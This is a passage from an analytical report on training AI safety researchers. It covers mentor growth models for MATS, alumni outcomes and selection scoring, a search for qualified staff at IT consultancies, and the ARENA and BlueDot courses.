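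M(t) = (1 − d) × M(t − 1) + s × f × M(t − D).

The first term counts the mentors who stay on, and the second counts the fellows from D years ago who now mentor. The table starts with 100 mentors and no former fellows waiting to join them. Each mentor supervises two fellows a year (f = 2), and 10% of mentors stop each year (d = 0.1). All these values are assumptions.

| Share of fellows who become mentors | Delay | Mentors after 5 years | Mentors after 10 years | Eventual yearly growth |
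|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 years | 83 | 83 | 0% |
| 10% | 3 years | 108 | 154 | 7% |
| 20% | 3 years | 156 | 368 | 18% |
| 20% | 1 year | 371 | 1,379 | 30% |
| 20% | 5 years | 99 | 193 | 14% |

At 5%, new mentors only replace the ones who leave. The delay matters about as much as the share. With a share of 20%, cutting the delay from three years to one gives almost four times as many mentors after a decade, but they would be much less experienced. A programme could also ask each mentor to take four fellows a year instead of two, which has the same effect in the formula as doubling the share. Some people can manage that. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has mentored about 60 MATS fellows. Most mentors, though, would presumably have less time for each fellow.

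The actual share of MATS fellows who become mentors is unknown, but 20% looks optimistic. According to an archived copy of its homepage from August 2026, MATS had trained over 527 researchers. If all 100 of its mentors in summer 2026 had been former fellows, which they weren't, they would have made up 19% of that total. Former fellows also mentor elsewhere, so the overall share could be higher.

MATS grew much faster than anything in the table, from 15 mentors to 100 in three years, or 88% a year. About half of all fellows would have had to become mentors to produce that growth from former fellows alone, even with a delay of only one year. MATS must have found most of its new mentors among researchers already in the field, and that group is finite.

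A government that wanted to train 2,000 fellows a year, at two per mentor, would need 1,000 mentors. In the model's 20% case with a three-year delay, the number of mentors falls for the first two years, before any fellow is ready to replace those who leave, and reaches 1,000 in year 16. A large programme would therefore depend heavily on established scientists from outside alignment in its first decade, and would have to teach many of them the subject before they could mentor anybody.

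### What became of the fellows

In January 2026, MATS said about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. Its homepage has since listed 75% for pre-2026 alumni, a drop that may only reflect newer alumni who haven't found a job yet. An earlier evaluation of 72 people from the first four cohorts, posted by the forum user utilistrutil, found 78% working on alignment.

Three-quarters is a high proportion for any training programme, but MATS selects its fellows strictly, so the figure doesn't measure how much difference the programme made. MATS has started to score applicants centrally, so it could compare how many people just above and just below its cut-off are doing safety research two years later, which would be much more informative. The figure also counts all jobs equally, regardless of the quality of the research.

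MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, from roughly a quarter of the people it had trained. MATS warns that this self-selected sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. The write-up's conclusions are also inconsistent with its own table, which is a more basic problem.

According to those conclusions, alumni mostly credit MATS with professional connections and a stronger résumé, and mention skills less often. In the table, however, skills come first with 32 mentions, followed by the résumé with 30, connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. Skills lead by only two mentions, so the order means little. The written conclusion makes sense if it groups the résumé, connections and references, which together have 75 mentions. A cautious reading is that alumni value what MATS does for their reputation and contacts at least as much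 as what it teaches them.

The employment figures are worse. In the conclusions, 50 to 80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organisations. In the table, which covers 106 of the respondents, the rows add up to about 95% at safety organisations and 81% at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. All 18 respondents in the most recent group are listed as working at frontier companies, and 94% at safety organisations. Someone at Anthropic might count as both, but it is very hard to believe that everyone in the group works at such a company. A coding error seems more likely, so these columns can't be relied on until MATS explains them.

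The publication column is at least plausible. About 64% of the 106 had published something since MATS, with lower rates in the newest cohorts, as expected when papers take months to write. A separate review of the 2024 extension found something similar. MATS reported that 75% of its 36 fellows published results in some form, including forum posts and code, and that a conference accepted 57% of those.

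The strongest evidence of a counterfactual effect may be in individual cases. MATS estimates that around 10% of alumni have co-founded a safety organisation or research team. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour. He writes that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because founders need to know and trust each other and the programme let them watch one another work. MATS chose to print his account on its homepage, so it isn't typical, but unlike a job count, it explains how the effect came about.

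### Do mentors only reproduce their own agendas?

A mentor helps choose the fellow, usually proposes or approves the project, and decides whether to endorse an extension, so the fellow's interests very likely move towards the mentor's. In the summer 2023 survey, about a quarter of fellows reported total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter picked a project from a list or had one assigned, and the rest were somewhere in between. If a field that is unsure which problems matter trains most of its newcomers this way, it may end up with many researchers who share its present opinions. This is a version of Wentworth's complaint that alignment rewards work on problems with quick, visible results.

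In that same cohort, a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved interpretability. One reader commented afterward that they would have preferred half as much of each, or less, and more work on neglected ideas. MATS replied that research which often "touches reality" has the highest expected value, and that it supports speculative work mainly as a hedge. It also acknowledged that its funders' preferences somewhat influenced its choice of mentors. The following winter, 52% of presentations featured interpretability.

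MATS has since described a more elaborate way to choose mentors. For winter 2024–25, it invited about 30 experienced people to advise it, and 12 were available. They rated prospective mentors from 1 to 10, with about four advisers reviewing a typical application. MATS generally accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more. It then chose some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected its advisers were biased. When judging applications in neglected areas, it paid special attention to advisers who specialised in them.

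The result was fairly varied. Interpretability researchers made up 28% of the applicants but only 18% of the chosen mentors, so MATS did not choose mentors in proportion to each field's applications. Ten of the 77 fellows, or 13%, worked on what MATS called AI agency, which includes agent foundations and research on how AI systems might cooperate. In McAleese's count, only 8 of about 600 technical staff worked on agent foundations, a much smaller share, although MATS's category is broader. Wentworth himself was a mentor in summer 2023.

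One commenter argued that outsiders couldn't judge the process from the number of advisers in each field, such as six in AI control and one in agent foundations, and asked for names. MATS first defended anonymity by comparing it to peer review, then published ten of the twelve names. They include Nanda and Ethan Perez, who have both been MATS mentors. MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. Even so, established researchers still decide which other researchers get to train newcomers. The process protects minority views that already have a respected defender, but a person whose agenda makes sense to none of the advisers will probably not get through.

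Fellows can still develop their own research interests. Jesse Hoogland joined a stream on deceptive AI, where he became interested in how models develop during training. He now directs Timaeus, an organisation that studies that question. The six-to-twelve-month extension gives others more freedom to do the same, since MATS expects fellows to work more independently by then. Company fellowships give them less freedom, because Anthropic's fellows work on questions that fit the company's research priorities and are mentored mainly by its staff. Funders who worry about conformity could therefore do more to reduce it by paying for independent mentors than by adding places at the companies.

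## Finding and recruiting people who already have the skills

If programmes such as MATS succeed mainly by selecting talent rather than creating it, a government could search the existing workforce instead of building new schools. To do so, it would need a cheap and reliable way to identify able people. MATS has tried to determine whether it has such a method, and a separate group of researchers has tried something similar with staff at IT consultancies.

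### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Each MATS stream used to review its own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS centralised most of the process and divided it into three stages. Applicants first described their background and chose their tracks, and a language model rejected those who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the remaining applications against written criteria. For the empirical track, which three-quarters of applicants chose, the grades went into a composite score:

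composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Finally, mentors reviewed the applicants to their own streams, tested or interviewed some of them, and ranked the ones they wanted. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,991 of 2,203 applicants passed the first screen, 804 reached the mentors, and mentors ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

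The formula favours people who are already close to the field. It multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. A physicist with the top research score of 4 could therefore end up with 2.4, less than someone with directly relevant experience who scored 3.

Applying also takes time. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant for autumn 2026 estimates that the first form takes one to three hours. At that rate, 2,200 people would spend 2,200 to 6,600 hours on it. The next stage required standardised tests, references and essays, with about a week to finish them. A student may be more willing to do this than a senior engineer with a full-time job.

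### What application scores predict

The main evidence on whether this works is MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses covering five cohorts, dated 10 May 2026. It names no author and has a website separate from MATS's, so crediting it to MATS is an inference. An employee or contractor probably wrote it, because it uses the programme's application records and mentors' ratings to recommend changes to the next round. A technical note cites a type of file used to give instructions to Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that AI did part of the work.

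The write-ups contain mistakes. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives applicants who score in the top tenth a 60 to 70% chance of being ranked by mentors. Its table gives 29% for the top fifth, and because the top tenth is half of that group, its figure can't be above 57%. The tables are probably more reliable than the summaries.

Much of the analysis relies on AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separated the two groups would give 1. Among all empirical applicants, the composite score had an AUC of 0.82. But applicants with low composites rarely reached the mentors, so the score helped cause the outcome it appears to predict. Among applicants whom mentors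 could actually review, the AUC was 0.68, which is useful but much less impressive.

These figures only describe who gets in. To find out whether the right people get in, MATS compared applications with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted admission in three successive cohorts, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78. But its correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The average weighted by cohort size is about −0.09, give or take roughly 0.14. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

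That advice goes further than the evidence supports, because mentors rate only the people who were admitted. When only people who scored high on a predictor are observed, its correlation with the outcome weakens, an effect called range restriction. The effect can be severe when a programme selects on several things at once.

Suppose 25 people apply, one for every combination of a coding score from 1 to 5 and a research score from 1 to 5. Their later performance equals the coding score plus twice the research score. Across all 25 applicants, coding score and performance have a correlation of 0.45. The programme admits the six people whose two scores add up to at least 8. Fellows with a coding score of 3, 4 or 5 all average 13 for performance, so the correlation among fellows is zero. Coding ability still helps every fellow, but the weaker coders got in only because they were excellent at research.

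Something like this may have happened at MATS. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for "mission alignment", with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. We would expect this pattern if MATS admitted some of the weaker coders because of their commitment to safety.

A small natural experiment also supports using the coding test. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, on the summer 2026 cohort, followed 14 people who missed the ordinary cut-off but went through on high coding scores. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had passed in the ordinary way. The sample is tiny, and impressing a mentor at the application stage isn't the same as doing good research. MATS still lists a coding assessment of three to five hours for empirical applicants to its winter 2027 cohort, and has added a 20-minute reasoning test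 to the first form.

Using all the application data together predicts mentors' ratings of fellows better than the coding test alone, but not by much. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that the data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings in the three cohorts, where 0% is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 100% is perfect prediction. The write-up summarises these figures as less than 25%, but two of the three are higher.

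Even the higher figures are probably inflated. Each regression covers between 55 and 67 fellows, and the later two use at least seven predictors. On average, seven columns of random numbers would explain 11 to 13% of the variance in samples of that size.

The ratings are also a poor measure of success. Mentors mark each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in the four marks, compared with about 25% if the marks were unrelated. The paper attributes this to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every mark. But good researchers may really learn more about safety too, and telling the two explanations apart would take a second, independent rater. Reviewers who grade fellows' research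 plans agree only weakly with the mentors, and if experts disagree this much about who did well, no entrance test will predict success very accurately.

People who hope to find original thinkers early will be more interested in MATS's test of research taste, which asks applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the lowest. The test had almost no correlation with the composite, so it seems to capture something that the application form misses. However, the mentors had asked for the test and presumably saw the results, which would by itself produce some agreement, and the analysis doesn't compare the scores with later research. In addition, 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as well, on average, as those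 with the top grade, so a government that gave such a test to thousands of people would need to supervise it.

A more traditional way to find skilled people is to look at their past work. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* examined which fellows published after the fellowship. In the two cohorts with a central review of applicants' earlier publications, that review was the strongest single predictor of later publication. The samples are small, but the result suggests that some of the papers MATS counts among its achievements reflect abilities the fellows already had.

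MATS can save mentors time by removing applicants they would almost certainly reject, but there is little evidence that it can identify the best few among the rest. This is a problem for funders who rely on a test to find a handful of exceptional people.

### A search through three million employees

MATS considers only people who have heard of it and chosen to apply. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for people who hadn't applied. With funding from Coefficient Giving, they examined IT consultancies, which hire out technical staff to other companies. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning services. Those 403 had about 3.27 million employees in total.

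The study counted people as qualified if they could train a language model such as GPT-2 from scratch, turn a written method into working code, find out why a training run had gone wrong, follow new research and explain their progress clearly. This is close to what MATS calls an iterator. The researchers ran keyword searches on LinkedIn and had three language models read about 250,000 profiles. For the largest firms they had only the keyword totals, so they generated artificial profiles to match them. Their central estimate was 1,121 qualified people (80% interval: 252 to 3,165), about as many as McAleese counted in the whole AI safety field in 2025.

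The true number may well be higher. The statistical model starts from an assumed share of experts at companies of each size, which can outweigh the evidence from the profiles. At OpenAI, with about 6,500 profiles, the three language models accepted 397, 454 and 845 people, but the final estimate was 96. Consultancies probably fit the assumptions better than OpenAI does, but nobody has checked them by hand on a large scale.

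Finding the individuals is much harder than estimating how many there are. Sensitivity is the share of qualified people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of unqualified people whom it correctly leaves out. On 585 profiles that two people had rated by hand, the combined method had a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.926. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that a flagged person is qualified, where p is the share of qualified people in the group:

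P(qualified, given flagged) = 0.79 × p / (0.79 × p + 0.074 × (1 − p))

The 0.074 is the share of unqualified people the method flags by mistake. Across all 403 firms, p is 1,121 out of 3,269,000, or 0.034%. The method would flag about 886 of the qualified people and about 241,800 of the others, so only 0.37% of the people flagged (one in 274) would be qualified. If the true number of qualified people were 3,165, the top of the interval, that share would be about 1%. Interviewing everyone on the list for an hour each would take one interviewer around 140 years of full-time work.

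The same method works far better on a smaller, more promising group. The shares in the middle column come from the study, and the last column shows the results of applying the formula to them.

| Group searched | Share who qualify | Share of those flagged who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| All 403 firms | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| Firms with 1,000 to 9,999 staff | 0.2% | 2% |
| Firms with 100 to 999 staff | 1.7% | 16% |
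| The 19 most promising firms with under 100 staff | 6.9% | 44% |
| The 585 profiles rated by hand | 26% | 79% |

The method looked good in validation because more than a quarter of the hand-rated profiles belonged to qualified people. For half the people it flags across all 403 firms to be qualified, it would need a specificity of about 99.97%. Its specificity across those firms might be higher than the 92.6% found in validation, since the hand-rated profiles included staff at AI companies, who are harder to classify than payroll consultants. But searching the whole workforce would be practical only if specificity were extremely high.

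Schons and colleagues advise funders to target the right firms and the right teams within them, rather than contact everyone the method flags. That seems correct, and it applies equally to a national exam for schoolchildren. When very few people have the ability you want, even a good test will mostly select people who lack it. Voluntary applications help because they raise the share of suitable people before anyone scores an application.

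The study also tested some firms directly, with better results. It approached 97 companies, more than half of them outside the group it had identified as machine-learning consultancies. Twenty applied and eight received a paid trial, though two of them chose not to charge. Each firm had the equivalent of two full-time staff for three days. They had to add a new "unlearning" method, which removes selected knowledge from a model in stages, to an existing research codebase. Two machine-learning researchers marked the code, the experiments and the written report.

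Three firms scored over 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three failed. AI agents from 2025 tried the same task and all failed. The results show that capable teams exist outside the field and that a funder can find some of them within a few months. The five-in-eight success rate can't be generalized to all consultancies, because these eight had already volunteered and passed a selection process. Three days on a well-specified task is also a fair test of the work a consultancy would do.

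### Recruiting established experts

In the trials, even highly competent consultancies wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the project's goals and direct it. A better search for consultancies would not remove this need. Hiring consultancies would give the field more people who can run experiments, but it would also increase the demand for people who can direct that work, who were already in short supply.

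One way to use outsiders without supervising them is to write down problems they can solve alone. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey published in September, does this for mathematicians. It is arranged by branch of mathematics so that readers can turn straight to their own, and each branch's section ends with at least one open problem that requires no experience in AI safety.

One of Levine's problems concerns two programs that can read each other's code and must choose whether to cooperate. An existing theorem shows that two copies of a program will cooperate if each is built to do so once it can prove that the other will. The theorem lets the programs search through proofs of any length, and Levine asks how long the search has to be in practice. A logician could work on this without leaving her university job or joining a fellowship.

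Akash made a similar proposal in 2022 for contests that break alignment into well-defined subproblems and advertise them to outsiders. Both approaches need an insider to choose the problems and explain why they matter, but one good problem can occupy many people. Both approaches suit theory better than experiments, where the next question usually depends on the last result. It is too early to know how many mathematicians will respond to Levine or whether their theorems will help anyone build safer systems.

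Capabilities researchers would need less technical retraining than anyone else. Some field-builders have proposed talking to them one by one and persuading them to switch. Supporters argue that each recruit would both speed up safety work and slow down the capabilities work that makes it urgent. The slowdown is probably small. Suppose progress in each field depends on the logarithm of its number of researchers, so that every doubling brings an equal gain. If there are 300 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, as in the 2023 estimate, a person who switches adds about 300 times as much to safety progress as they take away from capabilities progress. A leading scientist might be an exception, but the reason to recruit anyone else is what they can do for safety.

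Persuading them is difficult. Many have heard the arguments about AI risk without being convinced, and they have well-paid work they enjoy. An organised campaign could also annoy them. In a comment on Akash's list, someone hiring for this kind of outreach warned that most people would be a bad fit for it, because the status hierarchies among experienced researchers are more complicated than they look from outside.

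MATS now offers a way in for experts who are already willing to move into AI safety. In August 2026, it opened applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months, with up to 30 places a year across three tracks. The Bridge track is for professors, industry researchers and others from neighbouring fields who have a research record and need time to redirect their work towards safety. MATS says the track is not for people who are new to research.

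The selection process is very different from the fellowship's. MATS asks for a research plan, a sample of the applicant's best work and two references from people who know that work well. Applicants don't need a background in AI safety, which should suit the physicist who lost 40% of her research score in the fellowship formula. They also have to say what they would do if they didn't get a place. If MATS keeps those answers and follows up with the people it turns down, it will have another way to estimate its counterfactual effect. The first residents start in early 2027.

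As supporters of training programmes can point out, all these recruits still need training. A physicist has to learn how language models behave, what alignment researchers have already tried and which problems are worth her time. The consultancies wanted somebody else to supply that last judgement. But she already has the years of technical study that led Wentworth to recommend such recruits, and if she has run a research group, she also knows how to supervise people. A professor who joins the Residency in 2027 and spends a year learning the subject could supervise newcomers in 2028.

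## Courses and intensive technical bootcamps

A physicist who moves into alignment can learn much of what she needs without a personal mentor. Teachers already know how language models work and how to train and test them, so they can write lessons and exercises with known answers once and give them to any number of students. Some programmes teach through reading and group discussion, usually online and alongside a job. Others are bootcamps, where participants study full-time for nine days to five weeks.

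### Reading courses

The best-known reading course started as AGI Safety Fundamentals, with a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) An early round in 2021 had 168 participants and 28 facilitators. The organisers founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 and have run the course through it since. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes the 2023 version as eight weeks of reading and online discussion followed by a four-week project, at about four hours a week.

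Its successor is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, students read and write for two to three hours per unit, then meet on Zoom for two hours in groups of about eight, led by an AI safety expert. They study training on human ratings, interpretability, evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that participants in an earlier version valued the groups for helping them understand the readings, meet people and keep up with the work.

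### Five weeks at ARENA

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, set the pattern for longer bootcamps in 2022 with its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, now runs a similar programme in London. Its eighth cohort met from 25 May to 26 June 2026. The days began with a lecture. Participants then worked through coding exercises in pairs and could call a teaching assistant when they got stuck.

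The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants learn PyTorch, a standard software library for building them, and spend a day writing their own version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

In the second week they study transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and try to work out what happens inside one. For example, they look for induction heads, components that detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. They also train linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity.

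The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Participants build programs that learn simple simulated tasks by trial and error, then use one of the same algorithms to train a language model on human ratings.

The fourth week covers evaluations. Participants decide which danger to test for, have a language model generate test questions, and build an agent, a language model that can use tools and carry out a task in several steps. In the last week they do a short project of their own and get career advice.

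A graduate should be able to build and train a small transformer, reproduce well-known interpretability results and write a basic safety evaluation. These skills are close to those Schons and colleagues looked for in IT consultants. ARENA asked the 26 participants who finished to rate their confidence out of 10 before and after the programme, and to estimate how long each week's material would have taken them to learn alone.

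| Week | Task | Confidence before | Confidence after | Estimated time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | Use PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Interpretability | Build a one-layer transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | Build an agent with PPO, a common algorithm | 2.9 | 7.6 | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluations | Build a language-model agent | 4.5 | 8.3 | 1.3 weeks |

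Five weeks of full-time practice very likely taught participants something, but their self-ratings are a poor measure of how much. ARENA had no comparison group and gave no final test. The eighth cohort also rated itself a point lower in reinforcement learning at the start than the seventh had, although it came from a much larger pool of applicants. ARENA suspects that the cohort's many doctoral students were more aware of what they didn't know, in which case modesty alone could account for a one-point difference.

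The estimates add up to 9.6 weeks of private study to learn what ARENA teaches in four. One participant thought the speed mattered less than the "structure and motivation for it to actually happen". People like that would probably not finish the material without ARENA.

People who can't take five weeks off can choose shorter or part-time programmes. ML4Good (2026) advertised nine-day residential camps for about 20 people each, with separate technical and governance tracks. It looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, runs its technical programme part-time over 14 weeks.

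### The proposal for an AI safety "school"

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund, held a competition for project ideas. One entrant argued that the field was losing people because they had no clear way to gain skills after the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals, only a handful of reading lists. The entrant proposed an AI safety "school" that would add specialised courses in interpretability, agent foundations and value learning, which is research on how an AI system could learn what people want. For technical skills, the school would probably find the best existing courses, put them in order and add some way of keeping students accountable. A funder could pay for the school one course at a time or as a single institution.

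Several organisations between them now teach a good part of this. BlueDot Impact has a two-hour introduction, a 25-hour course on AGI strategy, the 30-hour technical course and a 30-hour Project Sprint, in which students do a small research project with weekly expert advice. It also teaches governance and biosecurity. ARENA covers interpretability in more depth and publishes its exercises. Neither lists a full course on value learning or agent foundations, but cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) includes the Iliad Intensive, a programme on the mathematics of alignment, with a round in January 2027.

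Students don't automatically advance from one course to the next, as they would in a school. In spring 2026 BlueDot Impact was rejecting about 75% of applicants to its governance course and warned that finishing the strategy course didn't guarantee a place. The courses also have no common final exam that employers could use to judge what a graduate can do.

### Why courses grow more easily than fellowships

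A course has a fixed cost, F, for writing and updating the materials, and a cost, v, for teaching and administration for each student. With n students, the average cost per student is F/n + v. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the materials cost £100,000 a year and each student costs another £300. The average is £1,300 with 100 students, £400 with 1,000 and £310 with 10,000. The average cost of a fellowship falls much less as it grows, because nearly all of the cost is in v, which covers each fellow's stipend and share of a researcher's time.

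Course materials cost almost nothing to copy, but keeping them current takes more effort. BlueDot Impact estimated in *Who we are* that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula by the end of 2023, without any active encouragement. After its seventh cohort, ARENA added five sets of exercises on alignment science, each meant to take a day or two, and it hoped to hire a full-time content developer because methods can go out of date within months.

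A shortage of facilitators used to be a serious limit on courses. In 2022, BlueDot couldn't recruit enough and sent last-minute messages to people it knew. It now hires teaching fellows who each lead five to ten groups. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports that BlueDot plans to train 100,000 people over four and a half years, or about 22,000 a year. In groups of eight, with 12 hours of discussion each, that comes to about 33,000 hours a year. If a full-time facilitator leads discussions for 20 hours a week, 46 weeks a year, BlueDot would need about 36 of them. Mentored fellowships would need about 1,000 mentors for just 2,000 fellows a year.

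Finding suitable students may be harder. When BlueDot tested advertising in 2024, each accepted application cost it £228 through LinkedIn and £345 through Twitter. An advertisement on Reddit produced no accepted applicants.

Many students also drop out. In BlueDot's June 2024 course, 67% attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project, up from 36% in March 2024 and 17% in February 2023. BlueDot had started keeping groups together for the project phase and added templates, weekly goals and more peer feedback. It made these changes together, so nobody can tell which helped. AIS Collab Germany, which ran discussion groups in 2023 and 2024, kept about half of its participants engaged to the end.

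Once a course is large, raising its completion rate reduces the cost per finished project more than adding students does. In the invented example, growing from 1,000 students to 10,000 cuts the average cost per student by less than a quarter. With 10,000 students, raising the share who finish a project from 17% to 50% cuts the cost per finished project by about two-thirds, from about £1,820 to £620.

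Good feedback is also hard to provide at scale. Students on the June 2024 course often got stuck on technical problems and wanted more help, and some found their classmates' comments of little use because the classmates worked in different areas. BlueDot hired people to judge the final projects, but setting up the recruitment took so much work that hiring them saved little time in that round.

### What became of the students

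| Programme | Enrolment | Completion | Jobs in AI safety | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | 342 offers from 450 applications | Not recorded | 123 by 2024, up from 18 at the start | None |
| BlueDot alignment course, June 2024 | — | 50% submitted a project | — | None |
| ARENA, January–February 2026 | 29 people from about 370 applications | — | 4 in hiring processes at the end | None |
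| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 27 people from 571 applications | 26 | 6 had jobs, all secured beforehand; 6 more in hiring processes | None |

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* compared participants' applications with their later online profiles and a 2024 survey. Of the 105 people who had moved into the field, 85 had already said they wanted to. BlueDot believes most of the other 20 would be doing something else without the course. But it counted everyone who was offered a place, and at the time it had no reliable record of who came to the sessions or did the reading, so some of the people it counted may barely have taken the course. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also drew a lot of attention to AI and could have brought some of them into the field anyway.

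About two years after the 2022 course, 36% of its students had jobs in AI safety. Among everyone BlueDot has taught, the share is about 14%, calculated from Gertler's figures. Recent students have had less time to find jobs, and BlueDot now teaches broader subjects. It may also be reaching people who are less committed than its early students, which would be very important for a government planning a larger program.

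ARENA's latest employment figures mostly reflect participants' backgrounds before the program. Eight of the 26 people who finished came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. Six hiring processes were still under way when participants were surveyed on the last day, so their outcomes weren't known. ARENA credits itself with starting two of the six.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes including BlueDot and ARENA, found that none had published results for a comparison group. It quotes Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, as saying "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". At ML Safety Scholars, an introductory course that paid its students in summer 2022, 90% of the students had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety. The audit also points out that a graduate's new job adds little to the field if the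 employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

BlueDot and ARENA, like MATS, could compare applicants just above and just below their cut-offs, as the audit recommends. If 25% of admitted applicants and 15% of similar rejected ones ended up in AI safety jobs, a simple comparison would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. BlueDot has far more students and could probably find enough people within a year, while ARENA would have to combine about nine cohorts.

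The cost figures are incomplete. BlueDot spent roughly £440 per student in 2022, or about £150,000 in total. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 to ARENA but doesn't specify how many cohorts the grant would fund. If it covered three cohorts of 28 people, the cost would be about £9,700 per person. A bootcamp like ARENA will cost more than an online course because it pays for participants' travel, housing and meals.

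### Can a course teach research taste?

A common criticism is that courses teach the field's vocabulary and bootcamps teach its engineering, but neither makes students better at choosing what to work on. BlueDot largely agreed about its own course in 2024. Jones wrote that participants picked up knowledge very well, but that most went from "poor" to "okay" in research taste. He judged this mainly from their projects, not from a formal test, and credited some of the improvement to a template for project proposals. He also wondered whether an alignment course was the right place to teach such general skills. But hiring managers kept telling BlueDot that job applicants lacked them, and too few course applicants already had them for BlueDot to admit only those people.

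Only one of the 26 participants who finished ARENA named evaluations as their favourite subject. Participants complained that the evaluation exercises gave less immediate feedback than those in other subjects, and some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation good. In reinforcement learning, students can see whether their program has learned its task, but an evaluation can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Some of the complaints may only reflect less polished exercises, which ARENA can fix.

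The programmes' main response is to add projects. ARENA ends with one, and held a hackathon in its latest round. BlueDot's Project Sprint also gives each student an expert adviser, although this brings back some of the demand for mentors that courses otherwise avoid. The better projects are competent research. Ivan Wiryadi, for instance, took probes that other researchers had trained to detect high-stakes conversations and tested them on Indonesian translations. The AUC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 on one model, and he concluded that the larger drop between artificial training data and realistic conversations was the more pressing problem. Finding a sensible next question about an existing method is much of what an iterator does. BlueDot selected this project as outstanding, so it doesn't show what the average student produces.

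BlueDot also treats its technical course as preparation for fellowships, where students can learn from an experienced researcher. This is reasonable while fellowships have room, but a national programme built mostly on courses would leave many people waiting for a fellowship. Someone could measure how much research taste the courses teach by giving students an exercise like MATS's research-taste test before and after the course, with different research ideas each time. Applicants who didn't get a place could take the same two tests for comparison.

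## Rationality curricula and whether good judgement can be taught

Research taste is hard to teach partly because alignment researchers seldom find out whether they judged well, so a bad habit of thought can last a whole career. Someone who devotes a career to interpretability may wait twenty years to learn whether that was the right choice. Raemon (the forum name of a member of the Lightcone team, which runs LessWrong) points out in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) that the field's most respected researchers still disagree deeply about which parts of the problem will be hard, and even about what counts as progress.

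Some people in alignment think newcomers should learn to reason well in general before they specialise, and Kross wanted his proposed school system to teach both general reasoning and specialist skills. The idea is older than most alignment training, and psychologists have tested parts of it.

### From the Sequences to the workshops

Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences as blog posts between 2006 and 2009. They use probability theory and experimental psychology to explain how people come to hold false beliefs and how they might notice when they do. In one essay, a physics teacher shows students a metal plate that is cool on the side near a radiator and warm on the far side. The students suggest heat conduction or air currents, but the teacher had turned the plate round before they came in. Their answers used the right vocabulary but would have "explained" the opposite result just as well.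 Someone new to alignment can give explanations like these using words like "deception" and "goal", and usually no teacher knows the true answer.

Reading about errors doesn't necessarily stop people from making them. In 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began running residential workshops where people could practise. Anna Salamon, a co-founder, writes in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) that CFAR held about sixty retreats of four days or more before 2020, at $3,900 for an ordinary place. She puts total attendance at close to 2,000.

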